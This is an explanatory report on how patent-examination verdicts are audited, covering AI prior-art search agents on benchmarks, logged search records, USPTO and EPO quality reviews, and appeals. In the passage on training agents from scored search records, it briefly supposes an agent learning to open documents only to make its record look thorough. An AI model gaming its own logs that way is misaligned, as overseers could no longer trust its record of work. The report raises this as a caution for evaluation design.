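The second row comes from USPTO's *CY 2024 PPH Statistics Data*. It covers applications that got faster treatment because another country's patent office had already found claims in them acceptable. The third comes from Wang and colleagues' PatRe benchmark, which includes later rounds of examination. The last comes from *What is the Probability of Receiving a U.S. Patent?*, in which Carley and Hegde followed 2.15 million applications and found that 55.8% became patents without the applicant starting a related application.

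A model that tends to reject applications would therefore score much higher on first decisions than on later ones. Wang and colleagues found this tendency in DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B, which rejected more than 90% of the applications that examiners had allowed. Most models on PatEx-Bench are newer, so they may be less biased toward rejection, but overall accuracy can't show whether they are.

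Suppose examiners rejected 880 of the thousand applications and allowed 120. An agent that always rejects gets 880 right. A second agent that correctly rejects 800 of the 880 and correctly allows 70 of the 120 gets 870 right. The second agent scores lower, although it is the only one that can tell good applications from bad ones.

The second agent is still a poor guide to which applications are safe to grant. Examiners rejected 80 of the 150 applications it allows. A benchmark should therefore report accuracy separately for applications that examiners rejected and those they allowed.

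Agents can also reach the examiner's decision for different reasons. A rejection may rest on unclear wording, which requires no search. Claude Opus 5 scored 56.9 out of 100 for naming the same legal grounds as the examiner, and Qwen3.6-27B scored 51.6.

### Agents against a single ranked list

An agent that searches, reads and searches again costs much more than a program that ranks the collection once. *Novel or Not?* compares the two at equal numbers of documents, by taking the first 10, 20, 50 or 100 patents that each agent's searches returned. The table gives the share of examiner-cited patents among them:

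| System | First 10 | First 20 | First 50 | First 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 ranking | 12.8% | 15.2% | 19.7% | 23.9% |
| BGE-M3 ranking | 16.0% | 19.7% | 26.1% | 31.9% |
| PatEmbed-Large ranking | 22.7% | 28.6% | 38.2% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 agent | 19.3% | 28.0% | 37.4% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B agent | 14.9% | 19.2% | 23.6% | 24.1% |

Claude Opus 5 found far more prior art than a single pass with either of its ranking tools, BM25 and BGE-M3, would have found. But PatEmbed-Large, a similarity model built for patents, did just as well without an agent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to agents on shorter result lists, because an agent's first searches are often exploratory, while a ranking lists the likeliest matches first. This should matter less at 100 documents, where the two still perform equally well.

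The best of these systems put less than a quarter of the cited patents in its first ten results. Applicants in the USPTO's search pilot also received at most ten results, although the office's tool may perform differently.

When the researchers gave an agent running the small Qwen3.5-4B model PatEmbed-Large as its search tool, its results barely changed. The share of cited documents that its searches returned rose from 23.2% to 24.6%, and the share it used fell from 12.0% to 11.6%. The researchers suggest that a better search tool returns more near-matches, which makes it harder to choose among them. A stronger model might gain more.

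An office could also use both. Two systems that each find 46% of the cited patents could together find anything from 46% to 92%, depending on how much their results overlap.

### Does AI miss two-thirds of the prior art?

The best agent used 32.4% of the cited documents, although its searches returned almost half of them. Neither figure measures how much of the prior art the agent found, because the documents an examiner cites are only a selection of it.

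According to *Multiple Retrieval Models and Regression Models for Prior Art Search* (2009), examiners look for a set of documents that will support their argument. Often a different set would work equally well. Suppose a patent claim has features A, B and C. The examiner rejects it as obvious by combining a document that discloses A and B with another that discloses C. If an agent finds two other documents that disclose the same features, its recall is zero, even though its rejection may be sound.

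Such cases could be common. In *USPTO Patent Prosecution Research Data*, 79% of the 4.4 million office actions included a rejection for obviousness and about 42% included one for lack of novelty.

Citation lists also contain documents that matter little. In *Automating the search for a patent's prior art* (2019), a patent attorney carefully judged which documents were relevant to a sample of patents. By that standard, the official citations included 86 irrelevant documents and left out 18 relevant ones. Some of the irrelevant ones may have come from applicants, who submit their own lists. This is one attorney's opinion, but it suggests an agent shouldn't aim to find every cited document.

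Recall is also a poor guide to *r*, the chance of finding enough to defeat a bad patent claim, because the same recall can correspond to very different values of *r*. Suppose an agent finds each cited document with a probability of 48.7%, independently. If the examiner cited three documents and any one of them is enough, the agent has an 87% chance of finding at least one. If the rejection needs two particular documents together, the agent has only a 24% chance of finding both.

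The objections so far make the agents look better than the headline suggests. But PatEx-Bench is also easier than a real search, because every cited document is in the collection, while real prior art may be in a product manual that no database contains. The collection is also small, with less than a tenth as many patents as the US alone has granted. It has only about a twentieth as many scientific papers as patents, and the agents did much better on the papers. Qwen3.8-Max's searches returned 69.6% of the cited papers, compared with 41.4% of all cited documents. Having fewer papers to search probably explains some of that gap.

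*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes a search of about 20 million US patent documents. The search used the same BGE-M3 model for its first pass and found only about 20.6% of examiners' citations. That system ranked paragraphs rather than acting as an agent, so the figure indicates only roughly how recall falls as the collection grows.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), who work for the patent software company PatSnap, partly addressed the labeling problem in *PatentAgentBench* by combining citations from several patent offices. They gave agents access to a commercial search service for 80 novelty searches. The answer key listed documents that examiners at any of the offices had marked as damaging on their own. Recall ranged from 1.1% to 42.3%, depending on the model and the harness. Claude Opus 5 scored 1.1% in one harness and 21.6% in another. Runs that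 failed to finish counted against the score, so these figures partly measure software problems. A combined key credits more of the valid alternatives, but it also penalizes an agent that sensibly stops after finding one sufficient document out of five.

PatEx-Bench shows only that the agents usually failed to reproduce the examiner's evidence, which is a narrower finding than the headline. Nobody knows how often they had found other evidence that was equally good.

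### Telling a miss from a valid alternative

Researchers could find out by looking at applications that the agent and the examiner both rejected over prior art, but on the basis of different documents. They would put both sets of documents in the same format, remove anything that shows where each came from, and ask patent experts whether each set justifies the rejection. The results would fall into four groups:

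| Examiner's documents justify rejection? | Agent's documents justify rejection? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent found a valid alternative |
| Yes | No | The agent missed the evidence and guessed the verdict |
| No | Yes | The agent found better evidence than the examiner |
| No | No | Neither rejection has adequate support |

Experts who see a long run of rejections might start to approve them by habit. The researchers could guard against this by mixing in test cases, such as documents that earlier experts had agreed were harmless. With 200 applications, they could estimate the share of valid alternatives to within about 7 percentage points.

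Applications that the examiner rejected and the agent allowed need a different test. If experts agree that the examiner's document defeats the patent claim, the researchers can give that document to the agent and ask it to decide again. The agent's search was at fault if it now rejects the application, but its judgment was at fault if it still allows the application.

When both the agent and the examiner allowed an application, someone would have to search again to check the result. The label is also doubtful in such cases. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* warns that if an office action does not reject a patent claim, the examiner may not have searched it yet or may have rejected it later.

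### Reviewing the search record

An overseer who saw only the verdicts would have no reason to prefer Claude Opus 5 to Qwen3.6-27B. To tell the models apart, the overseer needs to score the evidence behind each verdict and the search that produced it. This is not yet standard practice. One limitation Hu and colleagues list is that their benchmark scores what agents deliver but not how they worked.

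Japan's patent office commissions some searches from outside organizations, whose detailed reports become public once examination begins. The reports list the Boolean queries in order, with the number of documents each one returned, and link the cited documents to the queries that found them. For *Teaching Language Models to Narrow Boolean Patent Searches from Search Feedback*, Kawano, Marusaki and colleagues (2026) collected 38,397 reports whose queries a computer could rerun.

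One report, on an antenna, lists five queries that returned 147, 7, 76, 120 and 195 documents. Each query excluded everything the earlier ones had returned, so together they covered 545 documents. The second and third queries returned the two documents the searcher cited. If somebody later finds a damaging patent, a reviewer can check whether it was among the 545. If it wasn't, the queries were too narrow. Otherwise, the searcher skipped or misjudged it, and the reviewer can't tell which from the queries.

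A search can also return a document among so many others that nobody is realistically likely to notice it. When Kawano and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to write queries for 356 applications, the results contained 97.4% of the cited documents, slightly more than the experts' queries found. But for a typical cited document, the smallest set of results that included it had 995 documents, compared with 282 for the experts. After the researchers trained the model to narrow its searches, the typical set shrank to about 49 documents, but the share of cited documents found fell to 87.5%. A reviewer should therefore check the length of the result lists as well as their contents.

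AI agents can keep a fuller record than Michel's search firm did, because the harness can log every query, every result and every document opened. But the searches that work best for them are harder to audit. With a Boolean query, anyone can see why a document was included or left out. A similarity search leaves a document out because others scored higher, and there may be no reason that a person could check. The PatEx-Bench team trained a small agent that returned 37.2% of the cited documents using similarity search alone, but 25.1% using Boolean search alone.

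The records can also help developers train better agents. To train the small agent, which began as Qwen3.5-4B, its developers had a stronger model, GLM-5.3, carry out thousands of searches. They scored the records on how the queries developed, whether the passages the model had opened supported its reasoning, and the quality of the final office action. Training on about 3,000 of the best records raised the share of cited documents that the small agent used from 12.0% to 18.2%. Training on the same number of randomly chosen records left it at 12.0%. The scoring didn't rely on examiners' citations, so the improvement is unlikely to come from memorizing them. Still, language models did some of the scoring, and an agent trained this way for long enough might learn to open documents just to make its record look thorough.

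A reviewer who read every search result in Claude Opus 5's log and recognized every relevant document would raise the share of cited documents in use from 32.4% to only 48.7%. The rest never appeared in the results. To find them, the reviewer would have to notice what the agent had not tried, such as a synonym, another language or an unrelated field that uses the same mechanism, and run that search.

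## Spot checks: how the US Patent Office audits its own verdicts

Each year the USPTO's Office of Patent Quality Assurance spot-checks about 12,000 randomly chosen office actions, roughly 1% of the total. A specialist judges whether the examiner was right to allow or reject the patent claims. The USPTO reports the results to Congress and, according to GAO, ties managers' bonuses to them.

The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, which had also audited the AI search tools, examined these reviews in *The United States Patent and Trademark Office Needs to Strengthen Its Patent Examination* (2025). The audit covered fiscal years 2021 to 2023 and focused on continuing applications, which build on an earlier application by the same applicant and made up almost 24% of filings in 2023. It found that the patent office closely checked reviews that reported an error but hardly checked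 those that reported none.

### What a reviewer can catch

Reviewers use a standard form that covers four legal requirements: suitable subject matter, novelty, non-obviousness and a clear description. They call an office action "compliant" if it is correct on all four. An examiner can err by making a rejection that the law doesn't support or by failing to make one that it requires.

A reviewer can notice some missing rejections by reading the documents already in the file, but if a rejection depends on a document that nobody cited, the reviewer has to search for that document. If the 62 reviewers the auditors counted split the 12,000 reviews equally, each would do about 190 a year, with little more than a working day per review. Examiners have about 20 hours for an average application and can spend half of that searching, so a reviewer would struggle to repeat the full search. In a 2021 evaluation,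 the MITRE Corporation had already named limited review time as a weakness of the program.

When a reviewer approves the grant of a patent, the approval is therefore another "nothing found" report, probably based on less searching than the examiner's.

### Rechecking only the errors

Other people at the office may look at a reviewer's finding again, depending on what it was:

| Who looks again | If the reviewer found a legal error | If the reviewer found none |
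|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's supervisor | Always | Only if the supervisor chooses to |
| The examiner's supervisor | Always | Never |
| A quality specialist in the examiner's department | Always | Never |
| A panel of two or three other reviewers | If the department disputes the error | Never |

"Compliant" findings made up about 82% of the total. The director of the quality office told the auditors that supervisors should check some of them, but no written policy required it. The office could not produce evidence that anyone had checked any of them in the three years.

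The USPTO replied that a "compliant" finding records an agreement between the reviewer and a senior examiner, whereas an error finding records a disagreement, which needs closer attention. Checking disagreements more closely is a sensible way to be fair to examiners, but a less convincing way to measure how often they are wrong, because two people who have both overlooked a document will also agree.

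One-sided checking can even make the published error rate less accurate. Suppose reviewers look at 1,000 office actions and report 180 errors. Of these, 20 are false alarms, and the reviewers missed 60 real errors among the 820 actions they approved, so the true number of errors is 220. If the office rechecks only the 180 and correctly removes the 20 false alarms, it reports 160 errors, which is further from 220 than the original count was.

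GAO found a similar tilt at a later stage, when managers reopen finished reviews. Between October 2020 and May 2024, managers changed the outcome of 41 reviews for reasons other than technical mistakes, and 39 of those changes turned an error finding into a "compliant" one. In 30 of the 41 cases, the log contained no reason for the change. The office has a policy of not raising new errors once it has shared a review with the examiner's department, and departments have little incentive to report errors that reviewers missed, since this would lower their own scores. The 39 changes would shift the error rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because the office completed roughly 44,000 reviews in that period, but the errors that nobody looked for could be far more numerous.

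### A limit below zero

The office also ran consistency audits, which were supposed to identify unusually strict or lenient reviewers. For each legal requirement, it calculated the average rate at which reviewers found errors and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely their rates varied. It then looked for reviewers whose rates were more than three standard deviations above or below the average.

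For obviousness, the average was about 11%. If the standard deviation were 5 percentage points, the limits, set three standard deviations from the average, would be 26% and −4%. A strict reviewer could exceed the upper limit, but a lenient one could never fall below the lower limit, because no one can find fewer than zero errors. The lower limit is negative whenever the standard deviation is more than a third of the average, and the auditors found that this happened in practice.

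Eight of the 62 reviewers found errors at significantly lower rates than their colleagues in at least two of the three years, and the office audited none of them. One found obviousness errors in only 3 of 231 office actions.

A simple binomial test would have flagged this reviewer. It asks how many errors a typical reviewer would find in 231 actions if each had an 11% chance of containing one:

expected errors = 231 × 0.11 ≈ 25

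standard deviation = √(231 × 0.11 × 0.89) ≈ 4.8

Three standard deviations below 25 is about 11, so a reviewer who found fewer than 11 errors would deserve a closer look. The chance of finding 3 or fewer by luck is about one in 100 million. This test uses only the variation that luck would produce. The office's standard deviation also included real differences between reviewers, so the more the reviewers differed, the harder it was for the office's rule to flag any of them.

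A reviewer may find few errors without being lenient, because reviewers get cases from technologies they know, and examiners in some fields may make fewer mistakes. But even if the true error rate in this reviewer's field were only 5%, a typical reviewer would find 3 or fewer errors about 0.3% of the time.

The binomial version also has trouble with rare errors. If only 2% of actions violate a requirement, a reviewer should find between four and five violations in 231 actions on average, and the lower limit, three standard deviations below that average, is again negative. The office would need more than 440 actions per reviewer for the limit to be positive. It could instead directly calculate the probability that a typical reviewer would find no violations in 231 actions, which is only about 1%.

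The USPTO defended its method as a respected approach to quality control but acknowledged that it was better at finding strict reviewers than lenient ones. It said it was already testing a new procedure for auditing "compliant" findings. Because the old method had failed and the rechecks were missing, the office had no way of knowing whether those findings were correct.

### What happened to the errors that reviewers found

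The auditors also checked whether supervisors corrected the errors that reviewers found. Reviewers had found errors in 2,938 office actions on continuing applications. In a random sample of 65 of these actions, supervisors had not corrected the error in 23, or 35.4%. The 90% confidence interval is 25.6% to 45.2%, or between 752 and 1,328 uncorrected errors among the 2,938 actions.

In 10 cases, the office had issued a patent after a reviewer said the examiner should have made another rejection. In 15, an unjustified rejection had stood, so the applicant might have paid a lawyer to answer it or given up part of the patent for no reason. Some office actions had both kinds of error. Eleven of the 23 actions violated at least one of the four main requirements, and in 8 of these, the examiner's department had agreed with the reviewer but the supervisor still hadn't corrected the error.

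The computer system automatically puts a hold on a patent if a reviewer finds that it violates one of the four requirements, but any manager in the department can lift the hold, even if no one has fixed the problem.

Departments told the auditors that some errors no longer needed correcting because the applicant had amended or dropped the patent claim. This can be a good answer when the examiner missed a rejection, but it's a poor one when the examiner rejected the claim without legal support, since the applicant may have narrowed it because of the mistake.

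In 51 of the 65 cases, the auditors also found no evidence that supervisors had coached the examiner. The USPTO replied that supervisors regularly coach examiners, recorded more than 68,000 reviews in fiscal year 2023, and don't have to document every minor issue. So in most of those 51 cases, supervisors may have coached the examiner without recording it. It is easier to establish from the files whether the USPTO issued a patent with a known error.

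### Errors missing from the headline figures

For continuing applications, the error rate in the reviews was about 17%. That figure left out errors involving double patenting, in which an applicant tries to get a second patent on the same invention or an obvious variation of it. Reviewers found double patenting errors in 871 of 10,375 office actions on continuing applications, and including them would have raised the rate to about 25%. The office's chief patent statistician said that when the USPTO set up its measures around 2016, double patenting accounted for only about 10% of rejections. The share has since risen to about 14%.

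The office had also run separate reviews of allowed applications with many continuations, and found errors in almost 39% of those applications. It did not report these results either, because it had not picked the applications at random. That is a good reason to keep the results out of the average, but the office could have published them separately with an explanation. The office replied that its annual report links to data that include double patenting, and that it would publish the results of the separate reviews.

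The office also has no goal for the share of actions that comply with all four requirements, although it includes that figure in data that people can download. In fiscal year 2023, according to GAO, between 92% and 98% of the actions reviewed complied with each requirement, but only 84% complied with all four. The 84% figure is more useful because a patent that fails any one requirement can be invalid.

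### When supervisors grade their own examiners

Supervisors also spot-check their examiners' work. They must review at least eight office actions per examiner each year, and the results count toward the examiner's performance rating. GAO concluded that these reviews probably make examiners look better than they are.

The main problem is a division. To calculate an examiner's error rate, the office takes the number of reviewed actions with a clear error and divides it by all the actions the examiner issued that year, including those that nobody reviewed. An average examiner issues about 140. If the supervisor reviews eight and finds a clear error in every one, the error rate is

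8 / 140 = 5.7%

The limit for a "fully successful" rating is 6.49%, so this examiner passes. Dividing by only the eight actions the supervisor read would give an error rate of 100%. An examiner with 140 actions needs ten errors to fail, and fewer than 20% of examiners receive ten or more reviews in a year. A company would make the same mistake if it checked 50 of an AI system's 10,000 answers and counted the other 9,950 as correct.

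Supervisors also have a lot of discretion. They don't have to pick actions at random, and one examiner told GAO they were allowed to choose which work to submit. If supervisors find an error, they can handle it through coaching and leave it out of the error rate. In fiscal year 2023, about 84% of examiners received one of the top two quality ratings, one of which is supposed to indicate "rare, high-quality performance".

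Leniency can make sense if the purpose is to help examiners improve, as some supervisors argued. Examiners may learn more from someone who isn't about to lower their rating. But the office also uses these numbers to judge how well examiners follow its standards, and for that it needs a random sample and an honest count. GAO did not do its own assessment of examiners' work, so it couldn't say how much the ratings overstate the quality of that work.

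The USPTO agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to recheck a suitable number of "compliant" reviews. In November 2025, GAO still listed all eight as open, although a government shutdown had stopped it from updating its website.

### European audits of searches

The European Patent Office publishes how often auditors find more relevant prior art than the examiner cited, which is closer to what someone relying on a search would want to know. The EPO reports that this happened in 2.8% of the searches checked in its quality report for 2025, compared with 3% in its *Quality dashboard 2024 results* and 4% for 2023.

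According to slides by the EPO (2024), auditors are experienced examiners on three-year assignments to a separate unit. They randomly pick files that examiners finished on the previous business day and a manager has approved. The applicant has not received the search report yet, so the examiners can still correct it. An auditor records a finding if, for example, the report leaves out a highly relevant document or misses a major objection.

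In 2025, 94.0% of audited searches had no findings that might affect a patent's validity. The latest update of the *Quality dashboard*, for the second quarter of 2026, gives 93.3%. The two offices count different things, so although these figures look better than the American ones, they are weak evidence of which office searches better.

The sample is also fairly small. In the third quarter of 2025, the EPO's *Quality dashboard* reported a sample of 884 searches over two years. 2.8% of that sample is about 25 searches, and the 95% margin of error is about 1.1 percentage points, so much of the apparent improvement since 2023 could be chance.

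The average may also be misleading for "nothing found" reports. In 2025, 16.2% of European searches found no document that threatened the novelty or non-obviousness of any patent claim. If the missed documents were spread evenly over all searches, auditors would have found a closer document in 2.8% of these cases too. If they were all in this group, the rate would be 2.8 / 16.2, or 17%. A sample of 884 searches should contain about 143 that found nothing, so the office could report their results separately with little extra work. An applicant or a competitor would learn more from that rate than from the average.

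These figures are minimums, because auditors miss documents too. If they find a closer document in only half of the cases where one exists, the true rate is 5.6% instead of 2.8%. *GL B X 3.3 Account of the search*, a section of the EPO's guidelines, requires examiners to record what they searched, where and how, so that auditors can understand the search. This saves time, but an auditor who reads the examiner's account first may be less likely to search elsewhere.

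In late 2025 the EPO used its good results as a reason to shift some auditing from searches to granted patents. It also began averaging search results over 24 months instead of 12. Auditing less where there are fewer errors makes sense, but the results would also improve if auditors gradually became more lenient, and the office would then cut back its audits when it needed better ones.

### What a clean sample proves

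Suppose that the USPTO rechecks 300 randomly chosen "compliant" findings and every one turns out to be right. If a share *e* of all such findings is wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row is

(1 − e)<sup>300</sup>

If the error rate is 1%, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 300 is just under 5%. A clean sample of 300 therefore gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate after *n* clean checks is 3/*n*. The total number of findings makes little difference, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

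This assumes that the recheck catches every error. If it catches only a share *d* of them, the chance of a clean sample becomes (1 − *de*)<sup>300</sup>, and the upper limit rises accordingly:

| Clean checks in a row | Recheck catches every error | Catches half | Catches one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 9.7% | 49% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Three hundred rechecks that catch every error provide as much evidence as 3,000 that catch only one in ten. An office with a limited budget may therefore do better to check fewer verdicts more thoroughly. This is especially true of searches, because a quick second search could easily miss the same document as the first.

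The USPTO could staff such a check. Its reviewers issue about 9,800 "compliant" findings a year. At one working day each, rechecking 300 of them, or about 3%, would take fewer than two full-time reviewers. If 15 of the 300 turned out to be wrong, the office could estimate that 5% of all "compliant" findings were wrong, give or take 2.5 percentage points. That would add about 4 points to its overall error rate.

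### Sampling the discarded documents

Lawyers face a related problem when a court orders a company to hand over all its documents about a subject. They often use software to pick out the relevant documents, then read a random sample of the rest. If the sample contains few relevant documents, they conclude that the software missed few.

This works well when there are many relevant documents and the lawyers can accept missing some. Suppose they have found 20,000 relevant documents and discarded a million others. They read 3,000 of the discarded ones and find nothing relevant. With 95% confidence, fewer than about 1,000 relevant documents remain among the discarded ones, so the lawyers have found at least 95% of the total.

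In a prior art search, a single missed document can invalidate a patent. Suppose that the search has missed three such documents among a million. The chance that a random sample of 3,000 includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.003)<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.9%

The sample would contain none of the three missed documents more than 99% of the time, even though the search had failed. Someone would have to read about 632,000 documents to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

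A sample is more likely to catch a missed document if it is drawn from the discarded documents that most resemble the application. If all three missed documents were among the 5,000 closest, a random 3,000 of those would include at least one 94% of the time. But at two minutes per document, checking them would take 100 hours, perhaps ten times as long as another search. The sample would also miss an important document if the software had ranked it too low to be among those 5,000. On PatEx-Bench, about half of the documents that examiners had cited never appeared in Claude Opus 5's search results.

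### Searching again from scratch

An office can sample applications rather than documents and have someone repeat the search for each one. The second searcher uses the same skills as the first to focus on the few documents that might matter.

Patent offices can get second searches with little extra work, because inventors often file in several countries. In 2013 the UK Intellectual Property Office described how it used these searches. When an examiner noticed an equivalent European application, they counted the damaging documents that the British search had missed but the European or international search report listed. They also recorded how many of these documents the British examiner later cited. The second count shows how many of the missed documents mattered in practice. The method's main drawback is that it covers only inventions filed in more than one place, which may not be typical.

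The USPTO has come close to doing this too. In a now-closed pilot, its quality reviewers ran their own searches on randomly selected cases and evaluated the examiner's recorded search strategy. According to GAO, the office planned to assess the pilot through several kinds of feedback from examiners. A count of the damaging documents that only the reviewer found would have been a better measure of missed prior art than examiners' opinions.

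In 2024 the office ran a small experiment on another source of documents, the list of earlier material that applicants submit. One group of examiners read the list only after deciding whether the invention was patentable. In the preliminary results, about 93% did not change their first office action, which suggests that the list made a difference in roughly 7% of cases. However, the unit running the test had only 36 examiners, and a change in the office action may not mean a change in the decision. The design is useful because examiners decided before seeing the extra documents.

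To measure how often "nothing found" reports are wrong, the USPTO could select 300 applications that examiners were about to allow and have a second examiner search each one without seeing the first search. At 10 hours per search, this would take 3,000 hours, or less than two years of one examiner's time. The office has almost 9,000 examiners, so the time required is a weak reason not to measure the error rate. The measured rate would still be a minimum because, as with capture-recapture, both examiners may miss the same prior art.

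### Cases with a known answer

An office can find out how much its checkers miss by giving them cases it already knows the answer to. The checkers in such a seeded test don't know which cases are real. Airport security agencies do something similar when they insert images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners see during a normal shift.

The patent office could test its reviewers with applications whose defeating document is already known. Suppose it mixes 50 of them into the reviewers' ordinary work, and the reviewers catch 30. Their estimated catch rate *d* is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If the same reviewers then find errors in 3% of ordinary cases, the true error rate is probably closer to 3% / 0.6, or 5%.

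Seeded cases would also help explain why one reviewer found only 3 errors in 231 actions. If that reviewer caught as many seeded errors as other reviewers did, the ordinary cases were probably unusually clean. If the reviewer caught only a few, the office would have good evidence of leniency without rechecking all 231 actions.

Lei and Wright ran a very small test of this kind when they checked their text-matching software on six revoked patents. It caught three, for an estimated catch rate of 50%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 88%. A useful test needs at least dozens of cases.

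It is harder to find test cases that resemble the errors the office is worried about. The easiest way to make one is to take an application that an examiner rejected because of an earlier document, remove the rejection from the file and see whether the reviewer finds the document again. The office has plenty of rejected applications, but they involve only documents that examiners found. Reviewers would probably find these more often than documents that examiners miss, so the office would overestimate *d* and underestimate its errors.

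Patents that challengers have defeated with new prior art make a tougher test, because the examiner did miss the document. The USPTO's appeal board has invalidated hundreds of patents over prior art, so there are plenty of cases to use. But a reviewer could look up the outcome of a well-known case, and it may be in an AI system's training data. To test an AI checker, the office would need challenges too recent to be in the system's training data and would have to keep them secret until the test was over.

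## Appeals: who can challenge a patent granted in error

An appeal lets someone outside the patent office demand a second look at a decision, usually because it harmed them, whereas a spot check happens only if the office chooses to review its own work. Patent law offers several appeal procedures, but they serve rejected applicants much better than people harmed by a patent granted in error.

When an examiner rejects an application, the applicant is told, can read the evidence and has an obvious motive to contest the decision. The patent office doesn't notify the companies that a wrongly granted patent will shut out of a market. They may not learn of the patent for years, and then they usually have to find the prior art that the search missed themselves.

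### Before the patent is granted

In the US, a patent applicant can appeal to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal inside the USPTO, after an examiner has rejected their claims twice. The applicant pays the fees and the attorney. Three judges read both sides' arguments, and they uphold the examiner completely in somewhat more than half of the appeals they decide. Other appeals end before a decision because the examiner rereads the file and drops the rejection.

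The judges normally work from the documents already in the file and don't search for new ones. This suits an appeal against a rejection, where the two sides disagree about what a document discloses or what a skilled person would have made of it. It would do little to correct a wrong grant, and an applicant who has just received a patent won't appeal anyway.

Outsiders can send documents to the examiner while an application is pending. The USPTO accepts them from anyone who briefly explains why each one matters, and charges little or nothing. But the documents have to arrive early in the examination, and the sender can't take part in the rest of it. A company can use this procedure only if it watches new applications. It may also prefer to save a good document for a later challenge, because a patent is harder to attack with something the examiner has already read and dismissed.

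In 2007 the USPTO and New York Law School began an experiment, Peer-to-Patent, to involve more outsiders. Applicants, mostly in computing, agreed to have their applications posted on a website. Volunteers discussed them, suggested earlier documents and voted on which were most relevant, and the site sent the top ten to the examiner. Examiners used some of these documents in rejections. But the project covered only a few hundred applications, all from applicants who had volunteered for extra scrutiny, so it is weak evidence of how a crowd would do with applicants who would rather avoid attention.

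### After the patent is granted

In Europe, anyone can oppose a patent within nine months of its grant, without showing that it harms them. The official fee is under €1,000, but attorneys' fees in a contested case are far higher, and each side normally pays its own costs. Three EPO examiners usually decide the case, and at least two of them must not have taken part in granting the patent. Opponents contest only a few percent of patents. In most cases that reach a decision, the owner loses the patent or has to narrow it.

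The main American procedure is inter partes review, which has been available since 2012. A challenger files a petition citing earlier patents or publications that it argues invalidate the patent's claims. The USPTO may open a review only if the challenger has a reasonable likelihood of defeating at least one claim, and it can refuse even then. If it opens one, three judges consider evidence from both sides, including expert testimony, and generally decide within a year.

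| Procedure | Who can start it | When | Who looks for new documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's appeal (US) | The rejected applicant | After two rejections | Normally nobody |
| Third-party submission (US) | Anyone | Early in the examination | The outsider |
| Opposition (Europe) | Anyone except the owner | Within nine months of grant | Mainly the opponent |
| Inter partes review (US) | Almost anyone except the owner | From nine months after grant, but within a year of being sued | The challenger |

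Reviews are cheaper than trials but still expensive. At the March 2026 House hearing where Squires testified, Representative Scott Fitzgerald said a patent case costs an average of $5 million in court and about $500,000 before the board. *USPTO's Patent Policy Shift*, a lobbying document from the software trade group BSA and its allies, puts the cost of a review at $100,000 to $350,000.

At these prices, many wrong grants will go unchallenged even if everyone knows about them. A patent that costs each of 20 small firms $100,000 does $2 million of damage, but none of the 20 has a reason to spend $500,000 to remove it. The firms could share the cost if they knew about each other. Otherwise each would do better to wait for another to act, since a cancelled patent claim can't be enforced against anyone.

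### What challengers find that examiners missed

Reviews provide some of the best evidence about failed searches, because the document that the examiner didn't have is now on record. USPTO's *A study of unpatentability findings in inter partes review* (2024) looked at 166 patents that had lost at least one of their independent patent claims (those that don't build on another) in reviews decided in 2021. The judges relied on 304 separate grounds:

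| Documents behind the ground | Grounds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All new to the case | 223 | 73% |
| Some new, some already in the examination file | 59 | 19% |
| All already in the examination file | 22 | 7% |

Of the successful grounds, 93% involved at least one new document. This probably overstates how often wrong grants result from bad searches rather than bad judgment. The office can refuse a petition that repeats what the examiner already considered, so challengers have a reason to bring something new. Still, 24 of the 127 patents successfully challenged using only new documents had gone through examination without any rejection over prior art.

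Challengers also search for much longer than examiners do. The USPTO estimates that a diligent search for a petition can take 8 to 10 days or more, while an examiner has about 17 hours for the whole examination. If examiners spend 40% of that time searching, as GAO found, the challenger searches for roughly ten times as long.

The office then used these patents much like a seeded test. For 133 of the grounds, the main document was an American patent or application that had been new to the case. Reviewers searched again with current tools, without the board's decision to guide them. In 71 of the 133 searches (53%), the document appeared in a list of fewer than 500 results.

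The USPTO concludes that the other 47% lay outside the field that an examiner could reasonably be expected to search. That reading is generous, because the failure of a second search doesn't prove that the first was reasonable. Both searchers may have had the same habits. The 53% is generous too, because an examiner could easily overlook a document in a list of 499 results.

The test also left out the documents that are probably hardest to find. About a third of the references behind the 223 entirely new grounds were foreign patents or material other than patents. But examiners had already missed every document in the test, so a success rate of about half is not bad. An office that spot-checks patents like these by repeating the search should expect to miss about half of the errors, and possibly many more.

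In the 22 grounds that used only old documents, the evidence was already in the examiner's file. These grounds involved 17 patents, 13 of which had more than 100 references for the examiner to consider. Most of the decisive documents came from lists that the applicants had submitted. In half of the 22 grounds, the judges expressly credited an expert witness, whose help the examiner did not have. An applicant can therefore meet a duty to disclose by submitting a long list of documents, even if nobody notices the important one.

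### Why 40% of litigated patents is not 40% of patents

GAO's figure of about 40% of litigated patents being found invalid is easy to mistake for the error rate of the patent office. But very few patents ever reach a judgment, and those that do are unusual. The USPTO's study shows how unusual the patents in its sample were:

| | Patents in the study | All patents issued in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier documents cited, on average | 218 | 56 |
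| Share citing more than 100 documents | 43.6% | 8.7% |
| Share building on at least three earlier applications | 32% | 6% |
| Share with more than 20 patent claims | 49% | 14.3% |

Applicants spend this much effort on patents they expect to be worth money. An invalid patent on a product nobody wants can go unchallenged until it expires.

Let *q* be the share of all patents that are invalid, and let *a* be how many times as likely an invalid patent is to reach a judgment as a valid one. If the courts make no mistakes, the share found invalid is

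qa / (qa + 1 − q)

Very different patent systems can produce the same 40%:

| Invalid patents among all patents (*q*) | Relative chance of reaching a judgment (*a*) | Found invalid in court |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 40% |
| 25% | 2 | 40% |
| 40% | 1 | 40% |
| 57% | 0.5 | 40% |

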